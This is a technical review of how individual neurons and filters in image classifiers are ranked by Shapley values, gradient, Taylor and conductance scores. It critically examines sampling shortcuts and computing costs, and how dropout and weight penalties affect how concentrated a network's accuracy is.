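The run on Inception-v3 can't have ended by the stopping rule as printed. The interval for the filter at the cutoff is always centred on the cutoff, so that filter remains undecided until the interval extends no more than the tolerance ε to either side. With these settings, that takes at least 70,000 samples, even if the filter's drops do not vary at all. Ghorbani and Zou report about 3,000 orders, and after 3,000 samples the second term alone is 23 times ε. Either the run stopped for another reason or they calculated the intervals differently.

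The bandit step may not have saved much on Inception-v3 either. If the 100th-largest value is below 0.23 points, the interval of a filter with an average of zero still contains the cutoff, so the algorithm has to keep sampling that filter. For 100 filters to each exceed 0.23 points, they would together need to account for at least 23 of the 74 points. The average over all 17,216 filters is 0.004 points, less than half the tolerance. Ghorbani and Zou's evaluation count for this network includes a saving from early stopping but none from the bandit step.

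The guarantee is also weaker than it looks. *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization* (Maurer, 2009) improved the constants in bounds of this kind, and the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) states the resulting theorem. The theorem covers errors in one direction, for a given number of independent samples with values between 0 and 1. Using it in both directions with the same δ can double the probability of failure. A drop in accuracy can also be negative, so its values run from −1 to 1, and this range of 2 would double the second term.

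The number of filters is a larger problem. Each interval may fail with a probability of 10%, so around 1,700 of the 17,216 intervals could be wrong. For all of them to hold at once with a probability of 90%, δ would have to be 0.1/17,216 for each filter, and the second term after 3,000 samples would rise from 0.23 to 0.99 points. Checking the intervals after every order adds more chances of error, which a theorem for a fixed number of samples does not cover.

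### Computing cost

To measure overall accuracy, Ghorbani and Zou tested each coalition of Inception-v3 filters on 128 images, drawn at random from 25,000 for each order. One image changes V by 0.8 points, so a single drop in V is a very coarse measurement, and a precise estimate requires averaging many drops. The computation took 21 hours on 100 machines with 12 processor cores each.

With at most 1,500 evaluations in each of 3,000 orders, the total is at most 4.5 million, but Ghorbani and Zou report 45 million passes through the network. Counting each image as a separate pass doesn't explain the difference, since that would give 576 million. The running time fits 4.5 million better. The 100 machines had 2,100 hours of computing time in total, or 1.7 seconds for each of 4.5 million batches. With 45 million batches, each machine would have processed about 760 images per second on ordinary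 processors, which seems too fast for a network of this size.

Removing each filter once and measuring accuracy on all 25,000 images would take 430 million image passes, only a quarter fewer than the 576 million for sampling orders. Sampling orders is feasible because it spreads the images over many coalitions instead of measuring one coalition precisely. As a result, the experimenter learns each filter's average effect but almost nothing about any particular coalition.

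Different machines can work on different orders at the same time. In Ghorbani and Zou's published code, one program samples orders, and many copies of it can run in parallel. A second program collects the results and updates the list of undecided filters. Running the sampling program alone gives plain sampling with early stopping.

### Evidence that the shortcuts work

The best evidence for the bandit step comes from SqueezeNet, which has 2,976 filters. Ghorbani and Zou ran plain sampling and the bandit version to the same tolerance of 0.0001. Plain sampling needed about 100,000 samples per filter, consistent with the bound, whose second term alone requires 86,000 at δ = 0.05. The bandit version needed 8.7% as many on average. Most filters needed fewer than 10,000 samples, and a small group near the cutoff needed many more.

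The two sets of values had a rank correlation of 0.988, and one explained 97.5% of the variance in the other. Ghorbani and Zou conclude that the empirical Bernstein bounds are pessimistic, because the estimates are much more accurate than the bounds guarantee, and suggest better bounds as future work. One likely reason is the choice of *R* = 1, which allows for a filter whose removal takes accuracy from 100% to zero. If no drop exceeded 10 percentage points, *R* could be 0.1 and the second term would be a tenth as large. But an experimenter rarely knows such a limit in advance, and the stripe filters in the zebra example show that removing a filter can cause a very large drop if its backup has already been removed.

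We can't tell from a correlation across all the filters how many of the top 100 the two methods share, although the extra samples near the cutoff should make them agree more on that group. The correlation is also little evidence about Inception-v3, where each filter had at most 3,000 samples, including the automatic zeros. For that network, the main evidence for the ranking comes from the tests in which Ghorbani and Zou removed the selected filters and ran the network on separate images.

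A reviewer of Ghorbani and Zou's paper objected to the missing theoretical guarantees. Plain sampling has known error bounds, but the paper gave no regret bound for the bandit version, meaning a limit on how much worse it can do than an ideal strategy. The reviewer also asked whether the loop always ends, how many rounds it should take and how the amount of computation grows with *k*. The same reviewer recommended established methods for finding the best *k* arms of a bandit, and using them could have settled these questions. Another reviewer pointed out that earlier work had combined bandits with Shapley values, and a third asked for a comparison with existing approximations such as KernelSHAP.

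The average of 8.7% resolves one of the reviewer's doubts, whether the total number of samples had fallen or only the number for most filters. Both versions sampled the same filters, so the total fell by the same factor as the average. The stopping rule is still a weakness, because the filter at the cutoff can by itself keep the loop running for tens of thousands of orders after the other filters are settled.

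### Estimating one layer at a time

Ancona and colleagues reduced the computation differently, by treating each layer as a separate game. They could then compute a layer's outputs once for each image, store them, and rerun only the later layers for each coalition. They used the loss as V and drew only five samples per filter, with 100 images. On one graphics processor, this took 4 to 22 seconds per layer for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, so all 13 convolutional layers would take less than five minutes.

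A layer of 512 filters needs about 2,560 evaluations at this setting, or 256,000 image passes through part of the network. The images are also much smaller than those for Inception-v3. Five samples are very few for any single filter, but the result was stable enough for pruning. Over five runs, the average rise in loss that Ancona and colleagues used to compare rankings varied by about 0.01 around 0.31. That figure depends mostly on whether the ranking puts harmless filters first, so it is weaker evidence that five samples can identify the most important filters.

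### The sampler in continual learning

In *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning*, Vahedifar, Ray and Zhang (2026) applied Ghorbani and Zou's method to a network that learns several tasks in sequence. After each task, they estimate the filters' Shapley values and freeze the most important filters so later training can't overwrite them. Their network is a ResNet-18, with about 3,900 filters in its main path. They also use mean removal and keep the weights fixed while estimating the values.

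They changed the sampler in several ways. Their printed algorithm starts with all filters removed and adds them back in a random order. It ignores drops in failed networks instead of recording them as zero, so its averages describe working networks only. This leaves out the factor of about 0.09 that scaled all the scores in Inception-v3, and should affect the ranking much less than the size of the values. For the intervals, they use

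$$\big|\hat\phi_i-\phi^{(k)}\big| < z_\alpha\,\frac{\hat\sigma_i}{\sqrt{t_i}}$$

as the condition for sampling filter *i* again, where $\phi^{(k)}$ is the cutoff and $z_\alpha$ is a constant from the normal distribution, such as 1.645 for a 90% interval. These intervals are much narrower than the Bernstein bound, by a factor of nine in the first row of the table above, so the algorithm can settle most filters sooner.

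The narrower intervals omit the second Bernstein term. If a filter's first few drops are all zero, its sample variance is zero, its interval has no width, and the algorithm permanently stops sampling it. This could easily happen to a backup. The condition also has no tolerance, so the filter exactly at the cutoff remains undecided as long as its drops vary at all. As printed, the loop is not guaranteed to end, so the program that produced the results must have used an additional stopping rule.

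Vahedifar and colleagues measured how much time each shortcut saved on CIFAR-100, divided into ten tasks. The times are for one estimation on a single graphics processor, and the network's accuracy was measured after all ten tasks.

| Method | Time per estimation | Final accuracy | Spread of scores between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 5.2 minutes | 54.92% | 0.008 |
| With early stopping | 2.6 minutes | 54.84% | 0.012 |
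| With early stopping and the bandit step | 1.3 minutes | 54.70% | 0.018 |

Each shortcut halved the time, whereas Ghorbani and Zou reported savings of about a factor of ten from each. The direction of the order may explain part of the difference. An experimenter who removes filters from the intact network can stop as soon as the network fails, but one who adds filters to an empty network has to keep measuring V until the network starts to work. The algorithm also selected the top 10% of filters here, instead of 100 out of 17,216, which may leave more filters near the cutoff.

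Vahedifar and colleagues describe the speed-up as having almost no downside, because final accuracy fell by only 0.22 points. But the spread of the scores more than doubled, and they infer that the ranking stayed stable because final accuracy varied little, rather than by comparing the rankings themselves. If many different selections of filters work about equally well, final accuracy could vary little even when the ranking changes.

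The reported times also allow for relatively few orders. The network takes 0.4 milliseconds to classify one CIFAR-100 image. If the evaluations ran one after another and each took at least that long, 5.2 minutes would allow at most 780,000 evaluations, or about 200 complete orders. Evaluating on more than a few images would reduce the number further. So few orders may be enough to choose a tenth of the filters to freeze, but they would only weakly support claims about individual filters.

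Estimation took longer on larger images. On Tiny ImageNet it took 4.2 minutes per task, about a quarter of the total running time. Vahedifar and colleagues call the estimation time the method's main practical limitation and expect it to grow with the width of the network. They hope to update the estimates during training instead of running a separate phase afterwards. They also tried to calculate exact Shapley values on a small digit dataset, but the calculation was 30% complete after a week on four graphics processors. Even a calculation this slow is possible only with up to a few dozen units.

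### Learned estimators and weighted values

Another approach trains a second network to predict Shapley values directly. Panda, Tandon and Balasubramanian (2025), in *FW-Shapley*, did this for the pixels of an image and for training examples, though not for neurons. Their estimator learns by choosing values $\psi_i$ so that the sum

$$V(\varnothing)+\sum_{i\in S}\psi_i$$

comes close to *V(S)* for many random coalitions *S*. It therefore never needs to see a correct Shapley value during training. Once trained, it explained 1,000 images in 1.4 seconds.

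For neurons, such an estimator would be useful to someone who wants separate values for thousands of photographs, because each new photograph would need only one pass through it. It offers little for a single ranking by overall accuracy, because the experimenter would use it only once, and training it requires measuring the performance of many coalitions, the same computationally intensive step that sampling needs.

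The weighted values that Panda and colleagues estimate could be more relevant than the Shapley value. Two parameters control the weight given to coalitions of each size. At the setting that most favours large coalitions, those with at least 91% of the filters would receive about 77% of the total weight, compared with 9% in the Shapley value. In Inception-v3, most of the weight would then fall on networks that still work. Early stopping already limits the estimates to those networks, but it weights all their sizes equally, while the weighted value would favour the networks closest to intact. Using the weighted value would mean giving up the efficiency axiom.

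## How many neurons a classifier's overall accuracy depends on

Ghorbani and Zou ranked the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3 by their estimated Shapley values for overall accuracy on ImageNet. They then removed the highest-ranked filters and measured accuracy on the 25,000 validation images they had not used for the ranking.

| Filters removed | Accuracy on the test half |
|---|---|
| None | 74% |
| 10 highest-ranked | 38% |
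| 20 highest-ranked | 8% |
| 30 highest-ranked | Chance (0.1%) |
| 20 random | 74% |
| About 1,700 random (10%) | Network no longer works |

The 30 highest-ranked filters are 0.17% of the total, and removing an even smaller set might reduce accuracy as much. The number also depends on how the filters are ranked. Ranking them by conductance, a gradient-based score, required removing about twice as many for the same drop in accuracy.

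The top 30 filters are necessary for the network's accuracy, but they are probably nowhere near sufficient. Removing a random tenth of the filters destroys the network, even though that tenth contains, on average, only three of the top 30. Removing the whole top ten lowers accuracy by 36 points, so losing three critical filters would lower it by about 11 points if the damage grew in proportion. Most of the damage from removing a random tenth therefore probably comes from losing many ordinary filters at once, unless the critical filters matter far more when others are missing.

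### Where the critical filters are and what they respond to

More of the top 100 filters are in early layers than in late ones. Ghorbani and Zou find this consistent with the idea that early layers learn general features and deeper layers more class-specific ones. A filter that detects edges can help with all 1,000 classes, whereas a filter for dog snouts helps with only some.

Another possible explanation is the network's shape. Inception-v3 begins with five convolutional layers in a single chain, which have 32, 32, 64, 80 and 192 filters. Every signal passes through all five, although together they contain only 2.3% of the network's filters. Later layers split the computation among hundreds of filters on parallel branches, so a filter there will tend to matter less than one in a layer of 32, whatever either detects.

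The first layer also makes the headline number less surprising. Removing its 32 filters would reduce any Inception-v3 to chance, because the image can't reach the rest of the network by another route, so there was certain to be a set of about that size that the network can't work without. The finding that removing just ten filters halves the accuracy is more informative.

To see what the critical filters respond to, Ghorbani and Zou took the highest-ranked filter in each of seven layers and collected the images that gave its highest and lowest outputs. They also used Deep Dream, a method that starts from a random picture and repeatedly adjusts its pixels to increase a filter's output. Filters in the earlier layers distinguished white from black, or vertical stripes from smooth surfaces. Filters in later layers responded to how colourful or crowded a picture was. In SqueezeNet, their face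 classifier, the critical filters responded to properties such as background colour, skin colour, the angle of the face and the amount of hair.

None of these properties identifies a single ImageNet class, which is expected when filters are ranked by their effect on overall accuracy. The descriptions are people's interpretations of a few pictures per filter. Removing the filters confirms that they matter but doesn't test whether the descriptions are right.

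### Copies and vulnerability

Whether a network's performance depends on few neurons or many is partly a matter of how its neurons share information. Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Shannon observables*, propose two measures of this. Both use mutual information, written *I*(*X*;*Y*), which is the amount by which knowing *X* reduces uncertainty about *Y*. If $X_1,\dots,X_n$ are the outputs of the neurons, **X** is all of them together and *Y* is the class, the measures are

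$$\bar r=\frac{\sum_i I(X_i;Y)}{I(\mathbf X;Y)},\qquad \bar v=\frac{\sum_i I(X_i;Y\mid \mathbf X_{-i})}{I(\mathbf X;Y)}$$

The degree of redundancy, $\bar r$, is the average number of neurons that can each supply a piece of information alone. The degree of vulnerability, $\bar v$, is the average number of neurons whose individual loss would make the information unavailable. In the formula for $\bar v$, $\mathbf X_{-i}$ stands for all the neurons except *i*, so each term is a leave-one-out effect on information, which corresponds to the largest coalition in the Shapley average. Each term of $\bar r$ is what a neuron adds when no others are working, which corresponds to the smallest coalition.

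| How three neurons carry the class | $\bar r$ | $\bar v$ |
|---|---|---|
| Each is a copy of the class label | 3 | 0 |
| One carries the label, the others carry nothing | 1 | 1 |
| Only all three together reveal the label | 0 | 3 |
| Any two together reveal it, but none does alone | 0 | 0 |

The last row shows that a network can withstand the loss of any one neuron even if it contains no copies of that neuron's work. Training can therefore change how many neurons do useful work, how many copies of that work exist, or both.

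### SqueezeNet with and without dropout

Convolutional classifiers usually have no dropout in their convolutional layers. Ghorbani and Zou suspected that this affects the classifiers' critical filters, so they trained the second version of their face classifier with a 50% chance of dropping each filter at every training step. This version lost accuracy more slowly than the ordinary one when they removed the highest-ranked filters first. It also withstood losing almost half of its filters when they removed the lowest-ranked first. They suggest that dropout encourages redundancy.

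But removing the top 30 still destroyed the dropout network's performance, and Ghorbani and Zou conclude that it too has a small number of critical neurons. SqueezeNet's design makes this almost unavoidable, because the network alternates between wide and narrow layers, and the narrowest have only 16 filters. Dropout can create copies within a layer, but the network still has no route around that layer, so removing all its filters can make the network give every face the same answer.

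This network also fails differently from Inception-v3. Its two classes are split about 60 to 40, so once the network is broken and predicts the same class for every image, removing more filters can switch it to the other class and drop its accuracy from 60% to 40%. That drop doesn't measure the importance of the last filter removed.

### Weight penalties in a digit classifier

Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, tested a different influence on concentration, the penalty on a network's weights during training. They trained small fully connected networks with one hidden layer on MNIST, a set of 70,000 images of handwritten digits. Some networks had no penalty, some had an L1 penalty, which adds the absolute values of the weights to the training loss, and some had an L2 penalty, which adds their squares. The researchers repeated each experiment ten times,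 and all the configurations exceeded 90% accuracy.

They estimated each hidden neuron's Shapley value from a sample of random orderings of the neurons, setting the outputs of removed neurons to zero. In the networks with 200 hidden neurons, they compared removing the 40 highest-ranked neurons with removing the other 160.

| Training | Without the top 40 | With only the top 40 |
|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | Chance | Unchanged |
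| L2 penalty | Chance, with a less pronounced effect than under L1 | Unchanged |
| No penalty | About 50% | Slightly lower |

In the networks with penalties, the top 40 neurons were necessary and sufficient within their layer. In the networks without penalties, the top 40 were nearly sufficient, but the other 160 could still classify half of the digits, so the two groups' abilities overlapped. Zeroing neurons may exaggerate the effect of removing them in all three cases.

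Forty neurons are a fifth of the layer, so the concentration is much weaker than in Inception-v3. The test also can't show how many of the 40 were needed. If an L1 network used only 15 neurons, removing the top 40 would remove all 15 and give the same result.

Dixit and colleagues therefore also calculated an index of distributed computation. If $c_i$ is the contribution of neuron *i* and *N* is the number of neurons, the index is

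$$D=-\frac{1}{\log N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i\log p_i,\qquad p_i=\frac{c_i^2}{\sum_j c_j^2}$$

*D* is 1 if all neurons contribute equally and 0 if only one contributes. With 200 neurons, *D* is 0.70 if only 40 contribute, all equally, and 0.43 if only ten do. Squaring the contributions keeps positive and negative ones from cancelling, but it also gives a neuron that contributes three times as much as another nine times the weight, and it counts a harmful neuron the same as an equally helpful one.

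*D* was higher without a penalty at every network size. It fell as the networks grew, especially with penalties, but this is partly a result of the formula. If exactly 40 neurons contribute equally and the rest contribute nothing, *D* is 0.94 in a network of 50 neurons and 0.70 in one of 200. A larger network can therefore have a lower *D* even if just as many neurons contribute.

The index also differed between digits. It was highest for nines and lowest for ones, which are little more than a straight line. In networks with 100 hidden neurons, an L1 penalty produced a few "hubs" that contributed to many digits. Without a penalty, contributions were more even, but some neurons helped with certain digits and harmed others.

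Dixit and colleagues then measured how much a network relied on the same neurons for different digits. In a network with 50 hidden neurons, they listed every neuron's contribution to each digit, then calculated the correlation between each pair of lists. Digits that look alike, such as 4 and 9 or 3 and 8, had the highest correlations. A neuron that matters for nines is therefore likely to matter for fours too, which makes it harder to damage one class without damaging similar ones. Hubs would raise the correlations between all digits, so the differences between pairs are more informative than the correlations themselves.

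### Why dropout and weight penalties have different effects

Dropout and weight penalties are both used to stop a network from memorising its training data, but dropout made SqueezeNet more robust to neuron removal, while weight penalties made the digit classifiers more fragile. The difference is partly due to how each method penalises a neuron's strength.

Parhi and Nowak (2023), in *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization*, explain the effect of weight decay, which in its standard form is an L2 penalty. Take a hidden neuron with input weights *w* and output weights *v* that replaces negative values with zero. Multiplying *w* and the neuron's constant by a positive number γ and dividing *v* by γ leaves the network's output unchanged, but it changes the penalty to

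$$\tfrac12\left(\gamma^2\lVert w\rVert^2+\frac{\lVert v\rVert^2}{\gamma^2}\right)$$

where ‖·‖ is the length of a list of weights. The smallest possible value of this expression is ‖*w*‖‖*v*‖, which can be called the neuron's strength *s*. In the best solution, weight decay therefore charges for the sum of the strengths, not for their squares.

An unsquared penalty on neuron strength can switch neurons off completely. If the penalty is λ per unit of strength, a neuron that would reduce the loss by less than λ per unit is switched off. With a squared penalty, the first bit of strength adds almost nothing to the penalty, so a slightly useful neuron stays on.

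Dropout imposes a squared charge, at least in a simple case. Mianjy, Arora and Vidal (2018), in *On the Implicit Bias of Dropout*, analysed networks with one hidden layer, no nonlinearity, squared error and uncorrelated inputs of equal variance. If each neuron stays on with probability θ, training with dropout is equivalent to adding

$$\frac{1-\theta}{\theta}\sum_k s_k^2$$

to the loss. For a given total strength, this sum is smallest when all the neurons are equally strong. Mianjy and colleagues prove that the best solutions have this property, so dropout favours many neurons with limited influence over a few important ones.

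The next table compares the penalties for four neurons that have the same function and whose strengths must add up to 4. Each neuron has one input weight and one output weight. For the L1 column, the same rescaling argument gives a penalty of 2√*s* per neuron.

| Strengths of the four neurons | L1 penalty | Weight decay (L2) | Dropout (θ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0, 0 | 4.0 | 4 | 16 |
| 2, 2, 0, 0 | 5.7 | 4 | 8 |
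| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 8.0 | 4 | 4 |

L1 favours a single neuron, while dropout favours four equal ones. Weight decay favours neither when the four are exact copies, but it still eliminates neurons that contribute too little. This is consistent with Dixit and colleagues' finding that L1 produced stronger concentration than L2.

Dropout and an L1 penalty may, however, both leave a network that detects few different patterns. Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Implicit regularization of dropout*, found that dropout makes the input weights of hidden neurons gather around a few separate directions. Neurons whose weights point the same way respond to the same pattern, so a network trained with dropout may have several neurons for each pattern, while an L1 penalty leaves few copies. Dixit and colleagues did not test dropout, and Ghorbani and Zou did not vary the weight penalty, so neither experiment shows what happens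 when a network has both.

The theory also describes the best possible solutions, which training may not reach. *PathProx* (2022) reports that ordinary gradient descent with weight decay seldom finds such sparse networks, and proposes another training algorithm that finds them more often. *Variation Spaces for Multi-Output Neural Networks* (2023), however, cites experiments in which weight decay switched off whole neurons after many training iterations, so the length of training may matter.

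The number of filters a convolutional network uses depends heavily on the training algorithm and the task. Mehta, Kim and Theobalt (2018), in *On Implicit Filter Level Sparsity in Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained a seven-layer network with 1,856 filters and counted those that had become inactive. With an L2 penalty and the training algorithm Adam, about 70% were inactive on CIFAR-10. Plain stochastic gradient descent reached similar accuracy with no inactive filters. Adam also produced almost no inactive filters when there was no penalty.

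Mehta and colleagues suggest that Adam produces more selective filters. When a filter responds to few images, the training data rarely increase its weights, while the weight penalty shrinks them at every step. Harder tasks seem to need filters that respond to more images, and the share of inactive filters fell to 47% on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 and to zero on ImageNet. Weight penalties alone therefore probably don't explain why so few filters are critical in Inception-v3. The narrow early layers are at least as plausible a cause.

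*Topology and Geometry of the Learning Space of ReLU Networks* (2026) trained a network of 90 neurons to tell cats from dogs, using features extracted by a vision transformer. With an L1 penalty, 80% of the neurons could be removed without a significant loss of accuracy. For facial attributes such as lipstick, the figure was 80% to 90%.

### Residual networks and vision transformers

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the Inception-v3 experiment on the individual filters of a residual network or the neurons of a vision transformer classifier. Vahedifar and colleagues estimated Shapley values for the filters of a ResNet-18, but used them to decide which filters to freeze. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* tested ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, but removed single weights. It lists removing whole units as future work.

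Both kinds of network have skip connections, which add a block's input to its output. A signal can bypass most layers this way, so a narrow layer inside a block isn't a bottleneck. This should make accuracy depend less on a few neurons, except where the image enters the network and where the classification leaves it. One experiment on whole layers fits this expectation. *First Attentions Last* (2025) removed the attention step from one block at a time in ViT-B, a standard vision transformer. Accuracy fell far more when the step was removed from the first block than from later ones, except the last.

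Attention heads, the parallel units within an attention step, are closer in scale to filters. *Interpretability-Guided Soft Pruning of Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) kept only some of the heads in two vision transformers and retrained the models. All the versions exceeded 70% accuracy on ImageNet with slightly more than 16 heads. The smaller model normally has 72 heads and the larger has 144. This shows how few heads a network can use after retraining, but not how many the original network depended on.

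*Granular Concept Circuits* reports the closest equivalent to the comparison of 20 critical filters with 20 random ones. It tested CLIP-ViT, a vision transformer that classifies images by matching them to text. Removing the units that its method had linked to particular concepts lowered accuracy by 33.85 points, while removing the same number of random units lowered it by 0.81 points. This transformer's accuracy therefore also depends strongly on which units are removed, but the comparison doesn't establish how small a critical set can be.

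Two results from outside image classification suggest that the size of such a set varies widely. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) studied InstructBLIP, a model that answers questions about images. Its vision encoder, a transformer, failed only after 8% to 26% of its neurons were removed. In the component that passes visual information to the language model, removing 0.33% to 1.63% was enough, as one would expect of a bottleneck. The method may have missed smaller sets, so these percentages are upper limits on the share that must be removed.

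*The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) found that performance in language models can be far more concentrated in a few neurons. Removing three of more than 1.1 billion neurons made a model with 72 billion parameters collapse completely. Language models also have skip connections, so these connections don't guarantee that a network can survive losing a few neurons.

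## Faster scores: weights, gradients and fitted models of removal

Neuron Shapley took 21 hours on 100 machines to rank the filters of Inception-v3 for a single measure. Other scores need far less computation. Some use only the weights, some need one pass of each image through the network, and others use gradients, which describe how the output would respond to a tiny change in each neuron. These scores are useful only if they predict the effect of removing the neurons.

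### Weight size

The size of a filter's weights is the easiest score to compute, since it requires no images. Ancona and colleagues tested a version that sums the absolute values of a filter's weights. The reasoning is that small weights produce small outputs, which have little influence on the rest of the network.

Scoring a filter by the size of its weights ignores what later layers do with its output. Doubling a filter's weights and constant while halving the next layer's weights for its output doubles the score without changing the network's answers. Even so, Zhou and colleagues found that weight size was a good predictor of the damage from removing a filter.

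For single weights, the link is much weaker. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* found an overlap of at most about 25% between the largest tenth of weights and the tenth whose removal did the most damage. Part of the disagreement is probably noise. The CIFAR-10 test set had 6,000 images, so accuracy could only change in steps of 0.017 percentage points, and removing one of the roughly 11 million weights in a ResNet-18 will often change no prediction. Many weights therefore tie, and their order is arbitrary. According to the paper, the overlap results are most reliable for small networks such as LeNet-5, an early convolutional classifier.

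Large weights matter as a group. In ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, adding the same small amount to every weight in the largest tenth lowered accuracy by 45 points, compared with 15 points for the next tenth and 6 points for a random tenth. Dividing the weights produced a wider gap, 79 points against 3, but division changes large weights by more than small ones.

In the study, networks retrained for 20 passes through the training data recovered from losing any tenth of their weights except the tenth with the largest values. The paper is inconsistent about the lasting damage from removing that tenth. According to the abstract, accuracy was 10–20% below the original, but according to the results section, both ResNets fell to about 10% on CIFAR-10, which is chance, and stayed there. LeNet-5 also lost a lot of accuracy but remained above chance.

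Batch normalisation could explain why nearly all of this damage came from a narrow band around the largest 0.1% of the weights. Its scale factors γ usually start at 1, far above a typical filter weight, and a standard ResNet-18 has 4,800 of them, about 0.04% of its parameters. If the ranking included them, removing that band would make the normalised channels constant, and retraining the other weights couldn't restore the lost information about the image. The original LeNet-5 has no batch normalisation, so it wouldn't be damaged in this way. This explanation is only a guess, because the study's formulas include filter weights but not scale factors. Until someone rules it out, the result is weak evidence that a few extreme filter weights are irreplaceable.

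### Activation size and the Taylor score

Activation size is a neuron's average output over a set of images. A related score counts how often the output is above zero and treats rarely active neurons as unimportant. Both need only one pass per image, but neither measures how the output affects later layers. The neuron that always outputs about 5 would get a high score from either, even though its output barely depends on the image, while a filter that responds only to ski resorts would get a low score.

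The Taylor score takes the later layers into account. Let *L* be the loss on one image and *a* a neuron's output. The gradient ∂*L*/∂*a* is the rate at which the loss changes when *a* changes slightly. If that rate stayed the same all the way down to zero, removing the neuron would change the loss by

$$L(0)-L(a)\;\approx\;-a\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}$$

A backward pass computes gradients from the output back to the first layer and provides this for every neuron at once. One forward and one backward pass per image therefore replace the 17,217 forward passes that single removals need in Inception-v3. For mean removal, the deviation *a* − μ replaces *a*.

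But the rate rarely stays the same. In the earlier example, the neuron that always outputs about 5 feeds a unit that computes max(0, 0.4*a* − 2 + *r*). If *r* is 0.5, the unit outputs 0.5 and its slope is 0.4, so the approximation predicts that zeroing the neuron will lower the unit's output by 2. The real drop is 0.5, because the output can't go below zero. The approximation can also predict too small a drop when the output has levelled off (saturation). If the probability of a class is already very close to 1, its gradient with respect to a neuron is almost zero, even if removing that neuron would make the probability fall sharply.

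Ancona and colleagues tested a version for filters that averages the product of output and gradient over all positions in the channel, takes the absolute value, then averages over images. Because of the absolute value, a filter that harms the network can score as high as one that helps it.

### Pruning VGG-16 with each score

The next table gives the full results of the pruning test that Ancona and colleagues ran on VGG-16. Each number is the average rise in test loss, so a lower number means the score was better at identifying filters that could be removed with little harm. Fashion-MNIST is a set of small pictures of clothing.

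| Ranking | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| How often the output is above zero | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| Random order | 0.29 | 0.48 |
| Size of the gradient alone | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Taylor score | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| Weight size | 0.19 | 0.47 |
| Shapley value | 0.11 | 0.31 |

On CIFAR-10, weight size and the two gradient scores were hardly better than a random order, and counting non-zero outputs was worse. This is probably because the count removes rarely active filters early, and such a filter may be the main detector for one class. The Taylor score's poor result is less surprising, since the approximation describes a small change to an intact network, while the test removes filters until a layer has none left.

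The comparison also somewhat favoured the Shapley values, because only their ranking added twice the standard deviation to the mean. It did not include leave-one-out effects, so it is unclear how much of the Shapley values' advantage comes from averaging over coalitions and how much from actually removing filters instead of approximating the effect of removal.

Ancona and colleagues also pruned filters in most layers of two networks without retraining, using 100 images to compute the scores. The Shapley ranking did best at both pruning levels on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of 200 bird species. A random order came second for light pruning on CIFAR-10 but did badly on the birds, where the Taylor score came second. All these tests concern the least important filters, so they give little evidence about which score is best at finding the critical ones.

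### Conductance

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, proposed conductance, which deals with saturation by using gradients from many versions of the image. The versions run in a straight line from a baseline *x′*, usually a black picture, to the actual image *x*. If *F* is the class score and α is the distance covered, from 0 to 1, the conductance of a neuron with output *y* is

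$$\mathrm{Cond}^{y}(x)=\sum_i (x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

where *i* runs over the pixels. A filter's conductance is the sum over all positions in its channel.

Computed in this form, conductance requires the gradient of each neuron with respect to every pixel. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, showed that this is unnecessary. As α grows, pixel *i* changes at the rate $x_i - x'_i$, so by the chain rule the sum over pixels is simply the rate at which *y* changes. With *T* steps along the line, this gives

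$$\mathrm{Cond}^{y}(x)=\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\,\frac{dy}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha\;\approx\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\big(x^{(t)}\big)\,\Big[y\big(x^{(t)}\big)-y\big(x^{(t-1)}\big)\Big]$$

Each step multiplies the change in the neuron's output by the sensitivity of the class score at that point. The conductances in any one layer add up to *F(x)* − *F(x′)*. This resembles the efficiency axiom, except that this total holds for each layer separately.

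Suppose two stripe filters output single numbers $a_1$ and $a_2$, and the zebra score is min($a_1 + a_2$, 2). Both filters output 4 on the original image, so either one alone is enough to give the maximum score of 2. The first filter's output is proportional to the image's brightness, while the second responds only once the image is more than half as bright as the original.

| Brightness | $a_1$ | $a_2$ | Zebra score | Slope during the step | Credit to first filter | Credit to second filter |
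|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | | | |
| 25% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 50% | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 75% | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100% | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first filter's conductance is 2 and the second filter's is 0. If both filters responded in proportion to brightness, each would have a conductance of 1. The next table compares four scores in the two cases, with zero as the replacement value and the class score as *V*.

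| Score | Both respond from the start | Second responds late |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor score | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Leave-one-out effect | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Conductance | 1 and 1 | 2 and 0 |
| Shapley value | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |

Conductance can therefore detect backups that the Taylor score and single removals miss, but it may give one of them all the credit because of how the network responds to dim images. A reviewer of Ghorbani and Zou's paper wrote that conductance also satisfies the zero-contribution, symmetry and additivity conditions. The example shows that it doesn't satisfy symmetry as Neuron Shapley defines it, because the two filters add the same amount to every coalition but can have conductances of 2 and 0.

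### Does conductance predict the effect of removal?

Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance on GoogLeNet, an early version of Inception, with 100 ImageNet images. For each image, they took the ten highest-scoring filters and compared their scores with the drop in the class score when they removed each filter alone. The correlation was 0.79 for conductance, 0.92 for the product of gradient and activation (the Taylor approximation applied to the class score), and 0.07 for activation alone. They argue that the test favours the gradient-based product because removing one filter at a time resembles taking a gradient. Even if it does, the product is still the better choice for only predicting single removals, and it takes less computation.

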